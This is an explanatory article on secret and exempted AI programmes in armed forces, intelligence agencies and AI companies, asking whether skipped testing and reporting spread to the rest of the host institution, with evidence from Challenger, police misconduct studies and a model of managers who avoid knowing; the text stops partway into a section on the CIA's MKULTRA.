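# Secret and Exempted AI Programmes and Oversight in the Institutions That Host Them

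## What are secret and exempted AI programmes, and who hosts them?

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and the companies that build artificial intelligence all do some of their AI work in secret, or under a formal exemption from rules that bind the rest of the organisation. A military office may buy software without the usual reviews, and a company may run a new model on its own systems for weeks before any outsider can test it. The usual reasons are speed and protection from rivals or enemies. Most argument about such programmes is over whether the secrecy is justified and whether the work is safe. A separate question is whether the other units of an agency or company keep doing the usual tests and reports when one unit may skip them.

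The host institution, or parent institution, of such a programme is the agency, armed service or company in which it runs. The host's oversight norms are the shared expectations about what people must report, review, test or refuse. Some of these norms are written down and many are not, and a rule can stay in an office's manual long after the staff have stopped taking it seriously.

### Secrecy and exemption

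A secret AI programme is one whose existence or content the institution hides from most of its own people or from its outside overseers. An exempted programme is formally released from a rule that binds the rest of the institution, whether or not anybody hides the programme. A team that ignores a rule without such a release is breaking it.

The American rules on secrecy are public. President Obama set out the basic scheme in *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009), and the Information Security Oversight Office, a small body inside the National Archives, administers it. The order has three levels of classification, based on the harm officials expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. To read classified files, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement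 and a "need to know" the particular information.

Compartmentation limits each person's knowledge to what their task requires. Two engineers with identical Top Secret clearances may work on the same corridor but not be allowed to discuss their work with each other. This protects against spies but makes oversight harder, because the colleague best placed to notice a missing test may have no way of learning that it was due. On paper, though, secrecy does not permit anyone to break rules, and the order forbids officials to classify anything to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare an agency embarrassment.

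The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) defines a special access programme (SAP) as a set of security measures stricter than the classification level alone would normally require. Only a few top officials may create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, the 2009 order obliges them first to find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that ordinary controls are insufficient. The Pentagon divides "umbrella" programmes into compartments and sub-compartments, and counts each of these as a separate programme.

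SAPs also differ in how much the government admits. The public may know that an acknowledged SAP exists, though its technologies and methods stay classified, while even the existence of an unacknowledged SAP is secret. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, gives Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project, as a former example of an unacknowledged SAP. A waived SAP is an unacknowledged SAP that the Secretary of Defense has also exempted from the normal reports to Congress. Under section 119 of Title 10, the part of the US Code that governs the military, the Secretary must still give the information and a justification for the waiver to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee, eight legislators by the Federation's count. The Pentagon's 2024 instruction also allows a few committee staff to receive the information, and applies the same arrangement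 to the intelligence committees.

### Four combinations

Some AI programmes that deal with secrecy are neither secret nor exempt themselves. In October 2026 the Deputy Secretary of War (the Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War) ordered a pilot of AI tools that help officials decide what to classify. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that a named under secretary will oversee the work, that the first version has a 180-day deadline, and that there was an earlier public request for ideas from industry. It mentions no exemption from any rule.

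The Missile Defense Agency has operated under a public exemption. In 2002 the Pentagon let it depart from the normal processes for setting requirements and buying weapons, according to *Missile Defense* (2021), a study by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress. For years the agency's own director decided whether a major programme could move to its next phase of development. In 2020, 18 years after granting the exemption, the Pentagon gave that decision to an under secretary and required the agency to obtain independent cost estimates. By late 2021 the department had put over $174 billion into missile defence since the agency's founding. The auditors credited the flexibility with getting equipment into the field quickly, but also noted setbacks.

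A programme can also be secret and still be subject to every rule, at least under the regulations. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) has the department's General Counsel review the plans for a new special access programme (SAP) and its independent cost office analyse what SAP-protected capabilities cost. The chief of operational testing chooses which secret weapons purchases to oversee. An open programme would face much the same reviewers, but those reviewing a secret one need the right clearances. Outsiders can seldom check whether a given programme satisfies them. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Classified program FY 24-1* (2025), a notice from December 2025, consists of little more than its title and a statement that no redacted version of the report is available. The public can therefore learn that inspectors examined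 the programme, but not whether they found any problems.

The waived SAP is the clearest case of a programme both secret and exempt, because it is excused from the duty to report to full committees. A smaller example is the "carve-out", by which the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense relieves the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency of its usual job of overseeing security at the contractors on a SAP. The security standard still applies, because the Department of Defense's instruction requires whichever office takes over to apply at least the ordinary minimum. It seems worth distinguishing an exemption that drops a test from one that lets another office run it, because people working nearby learn different things from each.

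### The hosts

Armed services are the first kind of host, and their secret AI work is now substantial. ExecutiveGov reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was close to moving all such work away from Anthropic. The content of this work is secret but its existence is public, and running on a classified network does not in itself exempt it from testing.

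Intelligence agencies also host secret AI programmes, some of which examine other people's models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an order of June 2026 that sets up a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's part in the testing that August but did not name the participating companies.

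AI companies are the third kind of host, and their secrecy mostly rests on contracts and commercial confidentiality. A company's closest equivalent to a secret programme is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company before or without public release. Many of the rules that apply are the company's own, such as a policy that a safety team must test a model before staff use it, so the management that wrote a rule can suspend it without asking anyone. In a government department, by contrast, an exemption from a statute or presidential order needs some legal authority and usually leaves a written record. Companies' dealings with government are another closed area. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of a new process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI remained confidential.

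A single programme can have more than one host. In March 2026 the Pentagon was planning to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Training would take place in accredited data centres, the government would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. A cleared engineer might work under military secrecy for part of the week and then return to colleagues who work under the company's ordinary rules, so any effect on habits could show up in either organisation.

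### Spillover and its lookalikes

Spillover is a change in conduct or oversight outside a programme that the programme caused. Suppose a secret unit stops testing its AI models before using them. If the office next door, which has no exemption, also stops testing because its staff saw the secret unit get away with it, that is spillover. The secret unit's own failure to test is not spillover, however bad, because it happens inside the programme. Spillover can also make oversight stricter, as when a host tightens its reviews in response to a programme.

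The word "caused" carries most of the difficulty, because three other things can produce the same picture.

The host may have been lax before it took on secret programmes. The Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan inquiry into government secrecy, found nearly three decades ago that a "culture of secrecy" was deeply entrenched across the executive branch, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026). If so, secret programmes might be a symptom of the host's habits and have little effect on them. An Air Force case shows how hard it is to tell. In November 2017 the service issued a new policy on its SAPs. The Federation of American Scientists' *US Air Force Updates Policy on Special Access Programs* (2017) reported that the policy did not acknowledge the Information Security Oversight Office's authority to review them,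 although the 2009 order explicitly grants that access. The office's director called this an error. The omission could be spillover from the secret programmes, if drafters used to working without outside reviewers left the reviewer out of the service's own policy. It could equally be an old Air Force habit or a slip. Earlier versions of the policy, and Air Force policies unrelated to special access, would help distinguish between these explanations.

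The same cause may affect both the programme and the rest of its host. War is the standard example, because it creates secret programmes and also makes everyone else hurry. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo meant to turn the military into an "AI-first warfighting force". If a classified AI unit and an open one both shortened their testing that spring, the memo would explain both changes, even if the open unit had never heard of the classified one.

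The host's leaders may instead have chosen the change openly. Golden Dome, the US missile defence project, is an example in progress. *Pentagon casts Golden Dome as model for faster, risk-tolerant defense buying* (Erwin, 2026) quotes the deputy programme manager and reports that the Pentagon is deliberately using the project to test new ways of buying weapons. The general in charge holds a special post called direct reporting programme manager. Air Force and Space Force generals in such posts say that they do not intend the structure to be permanent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Acquisition Czars Say They’re Not Trying to Blow Up the System*. Yet in June 2026 another memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), created a similar post for drones. The arrangement is spreading, but through signed orders,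 which Congress or the press can dispute. If this counted as spillover, so would every successful pilot project. The distinction is harder to draw when an open order ratifies what offices had already begun to do quietly, since the order's date is then weak evidence of when the practice changed.

### Four candidate answers

The first answer is that practices spread. People move between units, managers learn what they can do without, and the exception becomes normal practice. The second is that practices stay contained. Compartmentation might even help, since nobody can copy an exemption they have never heard of, whereas other offices can see an open exemption like the Missile Defense Agency's and ask for the same. The third is that the host's own culture comes first and determines how careful its secret programmes are. The fourth is that exposure makes the host stricter, because new rules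 follow for everyone, including units that had no part in the secret programme.

These answers lead to different expectations about when norms change and where.

| Answer | Before the programme | Units with close ties to it | Units without ties | After exposure or closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practices spread | Norms hold | Norms loosen | Little change at first | Looser norms may persist |
| Practices stay contained | Norms hold | Norms hold | Norms hold | Little change |
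| Host's culture comes first | Norms already loose, or already strict | Same as before | Same as before | Same as before |
| Exposure makes the host stricter | No prediction | No prediction until exposure | No prediction until exposure | More rules and reports across the host |

Different answers can be true of the same institution at different times. Practices could spread for ten years before a scandal reversed them, so a host's strictness today does not show that nothing spread. The most useful evidence is therefore a dated record of what a unit tested and reported before the secret programme arrived, what it did afterwards, and whether people or managers had moved between the unit and the programme. Comparing units that had contact with units that had none is less useful, because leaders do not place secret programmes at random and may well pick the part of the organisation that was already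 most willing to cut corners.

Dated evidence of this kind is scarce. There is no recent government-wide figure even for the number of classification decisions, the crudest measure of American secrecy. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that the last count, for 2017, gave 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones (new documents that carry over an existing classification), and that the Information Security Oversight Office then stopped publishing totals because the agencies' data were so poor. The known cases are also a biased sample, because a secret programme that went badly wrong has a fair chance of reaching an inquiry or a newspaper, while one that kept to its rules and did not affect the work around it may stay classified for decades. The public record therefore probably contains too many examples of spread and exposure and too few of containment.

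## How can an exemption in one unit change the rest of an organisation?

Dated records of spillover from secret programmes are rare, so the case for expecting it relies on two bodies of research on other settings. Sociologists have described how a lapse in one part of an organisation comes to seem normal in others. Economists and criminologists have measured how misconduct spreads between colleagues, mostly in police forces, which keep complaint files on named officers. Both groups have mainly studied people who broke rules, whereas an exempted unit has permission, so their findings should be applied to it with some care.

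Their work suggests that an exemption can affect the rest of an organisation in five ways. Staff take habits to their next job, other offices reuse the unit's documents and tools, and managers elsewhere envy the unit and copy it. Overseers may get used to checking less, and a rule can stay in the manual after people have stopped following it.

### People who change jobs

Suppose an engineer spends two years in a secret AI programme that is allowed to skip independent testing, then takes over a small team in an ordinary office of the same agency. She knows the exemption does not cover her new team, but she has watched models go into use without independent testing and seen nothing go wrong, so she may put off the test when a deadline approaches. Her new colleagues can learn this habit from what she asks them to do, without her disclosing anything that compartmentation protects.

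The best-known theory of how people absorb such habits concerns something worse, corruption. The management scholars Ashforth and Anand (2003), in *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations*, call corruption normalized once members of an organisation take it more or less for granted and keep it going. They describe three processes that reinforce one another:

- Institutionalization: an initial corrupt decision becomes part of the organisation's structures and procedures, and people then repeat it as routine.
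- Rationalization: members develop self-serving justifications for the practice and may even come to admire it.
- Socialization: the group leads newcomers to see the practice as permissible or desirable.

Aizawa's (2019) summary of the theory, *Why Corruptions Become Normalized?*, describes a sequence in which leaders make a decision that then becomes routine further down the organisation. An exemption fits this sequence fairly well, since someone senior has to sign it.

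Newcomers learn a unit's excuses along with its practices, according to *Business as usual*, a related article on how corruption persists. Some of those excuses also apply outside the unit. If the engineer's old team skipped the test because the programme was urgent, that reason no longer applies once she leaves, but if the team told itself that the test never finds anything, she can take that belief to another office.

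In the theory, newcomers join a group that already shares the practice, but an engineer who returns alone is herself the newcomer, and her colleagues may pull her back to their own habits. The practice therefore seems more likely to spread this way when people return as managers, or several at a time, than when they return alone to junior posts.

### Documents and tools that other offices reuse

A secret unit that buys and installs AI models will write forms, contract templates and software for the work. Because the unit is exempt from independent testing, these include no step for it. If the office next door borrows a template, perhaps to save a month of drafting, it can skip the test without anyone deciding to. Staff who join a year later learn the job from the template, and will find it hard to notice the missing step if they have never seen it done.

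This is a clear case of what Ashforth and Anand call institutionalization, since the practice no longer depends on what anybody believes. It also needs no bad intent. Secrecy blocks much of this spread, because staff may not lawfully take classified documents out of the programme. But when officials clear a tool for wider use, they may leave behind the memo that explains why the tool lacks a test and which unit may use it without one. The recipients then get the tool without knowing the conditions on its use.

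Reuse of a secret unit's templates and software should be easier to detect than a change in attitudes. These files usually have dates and version histories, so an investigator with access could check whether an office dropped the testing step from its form before or after it received the secret unit's version.

### Envy of the exempt unit

The German sociologist Georg Simmel, who wrote the founding essay on secrecy in the early twentieth century, was more interested in how hiding things changes the relations between people than in what they hide. A secret divides people into those who know it and those who do not. This exclusion gives the secret value, because people tend to assume that whatever others keep from them must be important. Those who know the secret feel special, for reasons that have little to do with its content.

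The organisation scholars Jana Costas and Christopher Grey applied this to the modern workplace in the 2010s, in an article and then a book, *Secrecy at Work*. They treat secrecy as something people continually do together, whereas an older view saw it only as hidden information. It can be formal, as with clearances, nondisclosure agreements and restricted rooms, or informal, as with confidences between colleagues and an understanding of what not to mention in meetings. Both kinds mark out insiders and shape how they and everyone else see the group.

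An exempted programme can acquire this kind of prestige quickly. Other managers see the locked door, the fast purchases and the attention from the top of the organisation, and some will want the same. They may ask for their own exemption or imitate the unit's pace without asking. They cannot easily see what the unit does in place of the rule. A secret team that skips the ordinary review may have its own testers with security clearance, or a senior official who looks at its work every week. A manager who copies only the visible part works faster but without these substitutes for review.

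Leaders sometimes openly encourage other units to copy an exempted one, as the Pentagon has with Golden Dome. Copying out of envy is harder to trace, because a manager who imitates a glamorous unit seldom writes down the reason.

The line Simmel draws between insiders and outsiders may also have the opposite effect, by convincing everyone else that the special unit's freedoms belong only to that unit, just as most motorists do not take an ambulance as permission to run red lights. Few people can imitate an exemption that is kept secret. The riskiest exemption may be one that is partly known, because colleagues who hear rumours learn about the freedom but not its limits.

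### Overseers who come to expect less

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) retells the case before arguing that AI developers show the same pattern. Ring-shaped seals called O-rings were supposed to keep the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets closed. In the years before the accident, engineers saw that the rings were eroding in flight and recorded the damage openly. Each time a shuttle came back safely, people at NASA took the flight as further evidence that the design was safe enough, which made the next approval easier.

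Over time this reversed the burden of proof. NASA had once required its staff to show that a flight was safe. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the forecast cold could make the seals fail, but found that they had to prove the launch unsafe to stop it. They could not, and NASA launched.

Normalization of deviance is Vaughan's name for the gradual process by which people come to treat a departure from a safety rule as normal. In her account, the people who approved the *Challenger* launch were competent, followed the procedures and sincerely believed it was safe. She was arguing against the view that managers in such cases are "amoral calculators" who weigh the risk and gamble. *Challenger* is a closer parallel to an exemption than most cases of misconduct are, because at every stage somebody with the authority to accept the departure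 had accepted it.

Vaughan's companion idea, structural secrecy, explains why those higher up did not see the problem more clearly. Division of labour and hierarchy keep information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding it or avoiding it. People in each office know their own part of the work, and warnings lose detail as they are summarised at each level. A secret programme adds deliberate restrictions to these barriers, so its staff may have no permitted way to report a doubt that might have reached senior managers in an ordinary hierarchy.

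Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing employees, acting as authorised representatives of the US air safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Decades of mostly successful cooperation had led the FAA to trust Boeing where it should have checked its work. When FAA engineers raised concerns about the process, their managers overruled them.

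An exempted programme can start the same drift among overseers who deal with the whole host institution. A reviewer accepts limited documentation from a secret project, because the exemption allows it, and no accident follows. After several such projects, the reviewer may start to wonder why ordinary projects need more. Compartmentation offers little protection, because the reviewer is cleared to see the secret projects and applies the same expectations to every project. In the Pentagon, as the previous section described, the General Counsel and the chief of operational testing have duties covering both secret and open programmes.

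A clean record is weak evidence for the reviewer's inference that the missing test wasn't needed. If each untested project has a one-in-fifty chance of serious failure, ten in a row will pass without one about 82% of the time. The evidence is even weaker when the missing test is what would have revealed the fault.

Researchers are less certain about how common such drift is than about how it works. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail that found evidence of these dynamics in every sector. But they chose their own three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly after a disaster, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure.

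### Rules that survive on paper

In their 1977 essay "Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony", the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal rules and departments because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them, whether or not they help with the work. Rules adopted for that reason often make the work harder. Organisations respond by "decoupling". They keep the formal structure for show, do the work differently in practice, and avoid inspecting it closely enough to reveal the difference.

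An exemption can widen the gap between an organisation's written rules and what its staff do. A government agency that frees one unit from a testing rule will usually keep the rule for everyone else, since legislators and the public expect it. But its staff now know that important work can go ahead without the test. Some may begin to comply in form only, by filling in the test report after the model is in use or by choosing a test that the model is certain to pass. An auditor who reads only the manual will miss this, because the text of the rule has not changed.

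The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 illustrates how far practice can drift from written procedures. According to Barkett and colleagues, operators had for years handled routine anomalies with informal workarounds, without reporting or analysing them systematically, because nobody could treat every oddity as a potential crisis. By the time of the accident, what operators did differed so much from the procedures that they lacked the means to understand what was going wrong.

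Decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal rules and its practice, is weak evidence of spillover on its own, because the host may have been lax before any unit was exempted. A formal exemption is modest evidence that the rule was being enforced, since people seldom seek release from a rule that nobody enforces. If a unit had to fight for its exemption, the rule probably still had some force when the programme began.

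### What police records show about people who move

Researchers have quantified only one of these routes, the movement of people, and even that is difficult to measure. Colleagues may have similar records because they chose each other's company, work in the same rough district or have the same careless boss. If two colleagues influence each other at the same time, a simple correlation cannot separate cause from effect. The stronger studies look for an event that changes a person's colleagues for reasons unrelated to that person's own conduct.

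Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart, two behavioural economists, analysed records on about 35,000 officers and staff of London's Metropolitan Police from 2011 to 2014, using the changes in peers' records that arise when officers switch groups. They found that a 10% increase in peers' earlier misconduct raised an officer's later misconduct by 8%. PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* gives the example of a group of ten that gains one member with a history of misconduct, which raises the chance that another officer in the group will misbehave over the next three months by nearly 8%. If that is a proportional rise, as the wording suggests, a 5% chance would become about 5.4%. When officers with records left a group, the remaining members' misconduct fell.

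This is the closest measured parallel to an employee rotating out of a secret programme. *Peers and police peer misconduct* (Mitchell, 2019), a commentary on the study, points out that transfers expose a new group to the officer's influence. Police forces often transfer officers in response to bad behaviour, so the intended remedy may spread that behaviour.

Random assignment in Chicago provides better evidence than transfers do. Applicants to the city's police department receive random numbers that decide which training cohort they join, and they cannot postpone their start. *Intergenerational Transmission of Organizational Misconduct* (Frake and Harmon, 2023) used this lottery to follow 11,121 officers from 266 cohorts between 1980 and 2017. It measured exposure to misconduct by counting the complaints against an officer's fellow trainees during training. Cohorts that started in the same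 year had largely the same instructors, so comparing them mainly captures the influence of fellow trainees.

An officer from a cohort with one standard deviation more complaints went on to receive about 5% more complaints a year, on average, over the rest of the career. The effect was largest in the early years, shrank over the first decade and then levelled off. The average officer received only about 0.55 complaints a year, so the increase is small in absolute terms, at one extra complaint per officer every 36 years.

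Frake and Harmon then followed the 1,173 trainees who became supervising sergeants, and their 10,085 subordinates, between 2009 and 2017. When a sergeant had one standard deviation more complaints from the previous five years, complaints against subordinates rose by 8.4%. Sergeants were not randomly assigned, so this half of the study is weaker. But officers got a new sergeant nearly every year, which let the researchers compare the same officer under different sergeants, and they found no sign that commanders matched troublesome officers with troublesome sergeants.

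The subordinates' extra complaints came almost entirely before the sergeant had submitted their annual review, and the effect became too weak to distinguish from zero once they had moved to another boss. That looks more like people adjusting to what their current boss will reward or overlook than changing their convictions. Recruits, by contrast, retained for decades part of what they had picked up. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a manager who returns from an exempted programme may loosen a team's habits mainly while in charge of it, and the lasting effect would be on people whose first job was in the programme.

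Other studies with weaker designs point in the same direction. Ouellet, Hashimi and colleagues (2019), in *Network Exposure and Excessive Use of Force*, connected 8,624 Chicago officers through the complaints that named them together between 2007 and 2015. An officer whose co-accused all had earlier complaints about force was 66% more likely to face a new one than an officer whose co-accused had none. The sample includes only officers with at least two complaints, so it leaves out colleagues with clean records, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure may overstate an officer's exposure to bad influence. *Peers and Professional Deviance*, McCamman's study of police in Tucson, Arizona, also found that misconduct by peers predicts an officer's later misconduct.

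The pattern also appears outside the police. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, studied American financial advisers whose firms merged. A merger gives advisers new co-workers they did not choose, and these differ between branches of the same firm. Advisers whose new co-workers had a history of misconduct became more likely to commit misconduct, and the influence was stronger between people of similar background. A merger is a reasonable stand-in for closing a special unit and moving its staff to ordinary branches.

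Conduct in two units can change together because of personal ties between their members, even when neither unit's view of the rules has changed. *Peer Effects in Police Use of Force*, another Chicago study, by Holz, Rivera and Ba, looked at officers who had trained together and now worked in different districts. When a suspect injured one of them, the others became 7% more likely to use force during the following week, and 10% more likely to injure a civilian. The effect vanished within about two weeks. The researchers found no sign that the officers were imitating their injured friend or had learned anything that made them safer, and they concluded that the cause was emotional.

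### Why Dallas found nothing

The main evidence against contagion comes from the Dallas Police Department. Researchers used records of 1,165,136 emergency calls in 2013 and 2014 to identify which of 3,475 officers worked together each day, then compared the results with disciplinary records. They found no association between an officer's misconduct and that of the colleagues who answered calls with them. An officer's own disciplinary history, length of service and whether they worked in very poor neighbourhoods were better predictors of misconduct.

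It is tempting to average London and Dallas and conclude that misconduct is mildly contagious. The two studies measured different things, however.

| | London | Dallas |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a peer | People with the same line manager | Officers who answered the same call, in groups of five or fewer |
| What counts as exposure | Peers' earlier record of allegations | Calls shared with a colleague on a day when that colleague committed an offence, with the weight fading by 5% a day |
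| What counts as misconduct | Allegations | Only offences that the department punished |
| Result | 10% more among peers raises an officer's own by 8% | No reliable association |

People who share a line manager work under the same expectations for months, whereas two officers at a Dallas emergency call may spend an hour together because a dispatcher sent them both. The Dallas researchers suggest that friends and chosen advisers may influence an officer where assigned partners do not. Their measure of exposure is also narrow, because it counted a colleague with five earlier offences as a good influence if that colleague behaved well on the day of the shared call.

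The two studies also used different records, which may bias their results in opposite directions. The Dallas researchers received only cases that had ended in some formal action. Fewer cases get that far where officers protect each other, so a unit in which bad habits had spread might look cleaner on paper than a strict one. In London, the records may instead exaggerate peer influence. Line managers and supervisors there refer officers into the misconduct process, and *Disproportionality in Misconduct Cases in the Metropolitan Police Service* (2022), by MOPAC, the mayor's office that oversees the force, found their decisions inconsistent and subjective. A manager who refers everything will give a whole group long records, and an officer who joins that group will soon acquire one too, even without being influenced by colleagues. The London study used a method chosen to separate peer influence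 from factors like this, so the problem is a reason for some caution about the size of the effect but does not refute it.

The Dallas researchers also left out 131 incidents that involved more than one of the officers they were studying, to make sure they were modelling individual behaviour. The choice was defensible, but it removed the cases in which officers had most plainly misbehaved together.

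Finally, the Dallas data contained few offences. Officers committed punished misconduct on 1,082 of about 2.5 million officer-days. The main estimate was that one more call with an offending colleague lowered the risk of misconduct by 19%, but the p-value was about 0.2, so chance could easily have produced this result. Those two figures imply that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 41% to a rise of about 11%. The estimates shifted noticeably when the researchers assumed that the influence of a shared call faded faster. They took the cautious view that there was no association, but a modest effect could still have been present.

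The most likely interpretation is that colleagues influence each other through sustained contact, especially under a shared boss or at the start of a career, and that brief cooperation does little. If so, a secret programme would affect the rest of its organisation more through permanent transfers and promotions than through occasional joint meetings. But the evidence comes from a few police forces, and a study that measured both kinds of contact in one force could easily overturn this interpretation.

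### Forbidden acts and permitted ones

None of these studies involved an exemption. The officers in them were breaking their force's rules, and a colleague who noticed could learn that people do this and get away with it. Someone who notices an exempted unit learns that senior people consider the rule dispensable, at least in some circumstances. It is not obvious which lesson spreads more easily through an organisation.

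Approval from the top may make the practice more persuasive, because it removes the fear of punishment and supplies a respectable excuse, leaving employees little to rationalise. Jenkins and Delbridge studied a company where employees accepted lying as an intrinsic part of the job, central to the firm's commercial success since its founding. They used Ashforth and Anand's three processes to explain how the lying lasted, and found that the processes had to fit together more closely than studies of corruption suggest. A practice that the organisation itself accepts can therefore become normal. But the whole company had accepted this one, so the case doesn't show whether it would have spread from a single department.

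Permission may also keep a practice from spreading. A good exemption states the unit, the rule and the reason, so people outside the unit can see that they do not qualify. Misconduct has no such written limits. When a police officer takes free meals, no document explains why other officers may not. On this view, the danger lies in vague exemptions, whose scope people have to guess, and in secret ones, whose terms most of the host institution cannot read. None of the studies above compares clear exemptions with vague ones.

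The police studies also count acts of misconduct, whereas the oversight norms at issue here are mostly about reporting, testing and review. The nearest evidence is a small study, *Social embeddedness and organisational justice in a UK police force*, which asked 86 response officers in one English county force what they would do in imagined scenarios. Officers who thought their peers would disapprove of the misconduct were more likely to say that they would report it. If the same is true of real conduct, a secret programme could weaken reporting elsewhere just by making colleagues seem less bothered by misconduct, even if nobody breaks a rule. However, officers may be readier to say in a survey that they would report a colleague than to do it.

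Lancaster University's *Mind the gap* describes a review which found that only 12.4% of the scenarios researchers use to study police misconduct featured a supervisor or higher-ranking officer as the wrongdoer. In an exempted programme, the exemption nearly always comes from above, so existing surveys have the least evidence on the question that matters most, which is whether staff will object to something their own leaders have approved.

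No police force in these studies isolated one of its units and forbade its members to discuss their work, so the results cannot show how much of the influence between officers compartmentation would block. There is weak evidence that habits can spread without anyone reading a record of them. Chicago's complaint files were closed to other officers during the years that Frake and Harmon studied, so influence must have passed through what people saw and heard at work.

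## Why do managers of secret programmes choose not to look?

A secret programme can escape oversight because its managers avoid learning too much about it. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) try to explain why secretive bodies such as the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) have produced so many radical inventions. Their explanation depends on managers who could find out what their researchers are doing but choose not to.

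### The cost of knowing

The model has two people, a researcher with a risky idea and her manager. To learn whether the idea works, somebody has to run a pilot study that would cause trouble if it came out, perhaps because it wastes public money or experiments on people without their consent. The political cost of the study is the harm they expect from it, including prosecution, disgrace, dismissal and a bad conscience. Whoever authorises the study suffers this harm in full, and the other person suffers a share of it, x, between 0 and 1. If x is 0.3, a manager who knew nothing suffers 30% as much as one who signed the order. Putting the finished idea into use has a second political cost, which is shared in the same way.

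In an open agency the researcher cannot start without the manager's approval. The manager would bear the whole cost of the study and, if it went well, of using the result, so he turns down many ideas that might have worked. In a secret agency the researcher can run the study without telling him and bring him the results if they are good. She then bears the full cost of the study, and he bears the full cost of using the result. Joseph and Poznansky call this cost passing. It can make secret research worthwhile even when the two want the same things and fear the same penalties. Theories of delegation usually assume instead that subordinates hide their work because they want something different from the boss.

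Joseph and Poznansky found conditions in which a manager who could check on a researcher perfectly and for free chooses not to, although he can guess that a researcher who hides her work is doing something he would forbid. In the standard theory, managers fail to check on subordinates because checking is expensive and unreliable, so this manager would always check.

### A worked example

This example simplifies the model and uses invented numbers. A manager suspects that a researcher is running a controversial experiment. He expects a benefit of 8 from letting it finish, after allowing for the chance that it fails. The political damage from authorising it is 10.

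If the manager looks, he has to decide whether to authorise the experiment. Authorising it would leave him with 8 − 10 = −2 and stopping it would leave him with 0, so he stops it. If he does not look, he bears only his share of the cost.

| Share x that an ignorant manager bears | What he expects if he does not look | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 − 3 = 5 | Lets it run without asking |
| 0.9 | 8 − 9 = −1 | Looks, and stops it |

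At x = 0.3, the inspection itself would not make the manager worse off, but the knowledge would leave him 5 worse off, because he could no longer let the work go on. The two choices are equally good for him at x = 0.8.

The researcher has to find the bargain worthwhile too. Suppose the manager's 8 comes from an even chance that the idea succeeds, in which case it is worth 24 but whoever approves its use bears a cost of 8. At x = 0.3 the researcher bears 2.4 of that cost, so she expects half of 21.6, or 10.8, which is just enough to justify bearing the 10 for the experiment. At x = 0.9 she expects only 8.4 and drops the idea. Raising x can therefore stop the work before anyone needs to inspect it.

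In the full model, the manager does not know exactly how bad the hidden experiment is, and the 10 is his estimate. Researchers ask openly about mild experiments and abandon the very worst, because even they would lose too much by running them. The experiments kept secret are ones the manager would refuse to approve but would still like somebody to do.

A researcher working alone could also invent good results. The manager's best protection against this is to pick someone who cares little about the ethics of the study and a great deal about whether the product would serve the country. Joseph and Poznansky call such people "unscrupulous patriots". If managers do choose this way, a secret programme starts with staff who were already more willing than most to set rules aside.

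### Why a legislature might keep x low

A legislature could remove the excuse of ignorance by holding managers responsible for whatever their subordinates do. Joseph and Poznansky add Congress to the model as a third player that sets x for all future programmes before anyone knows what those programmes will be. Congress may keep x low for two reasons.

Congress may want the inventions, and if the likely abuses look small beside what is at stake abroad, it tolerates them for the same reason that the manager does not look. Congress may also fear spies. A high x gives managers a reason to ask questions and keep records, which can spread a secret to more people whom a foreign service could recruit. Leaked ideas about schools would do a country little harm, so legislators have no such reason to protect an education official's ignorance.

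The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because American intelligence agencies have had wide freedom to keep internal secrets since 1947, so there is no period of tighter limits to compare. Joseph and Poznansky accept that inertia could account for some of the pattern. Legislators may also prefer not to know, for the same reasons as managers. The Pentagon reports waived special access programmes to only about eight members of Congress, which lets the other members of the defence committees claim ignorance.

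### The CIA's drug experiments

Joseph and Poznansky's main test case is MKULTRA, the CIA's search for drugs and other ways to control human behaviour. American officials in the early 1950s believed that the Soviet Union and China had mastered brainwashing. In April 1953 Richard Helms, then a senior official in the CIA's clandestine branch, proposed a special way of paying for the most sensitive research, and the director, Allen Dulles, approved it.

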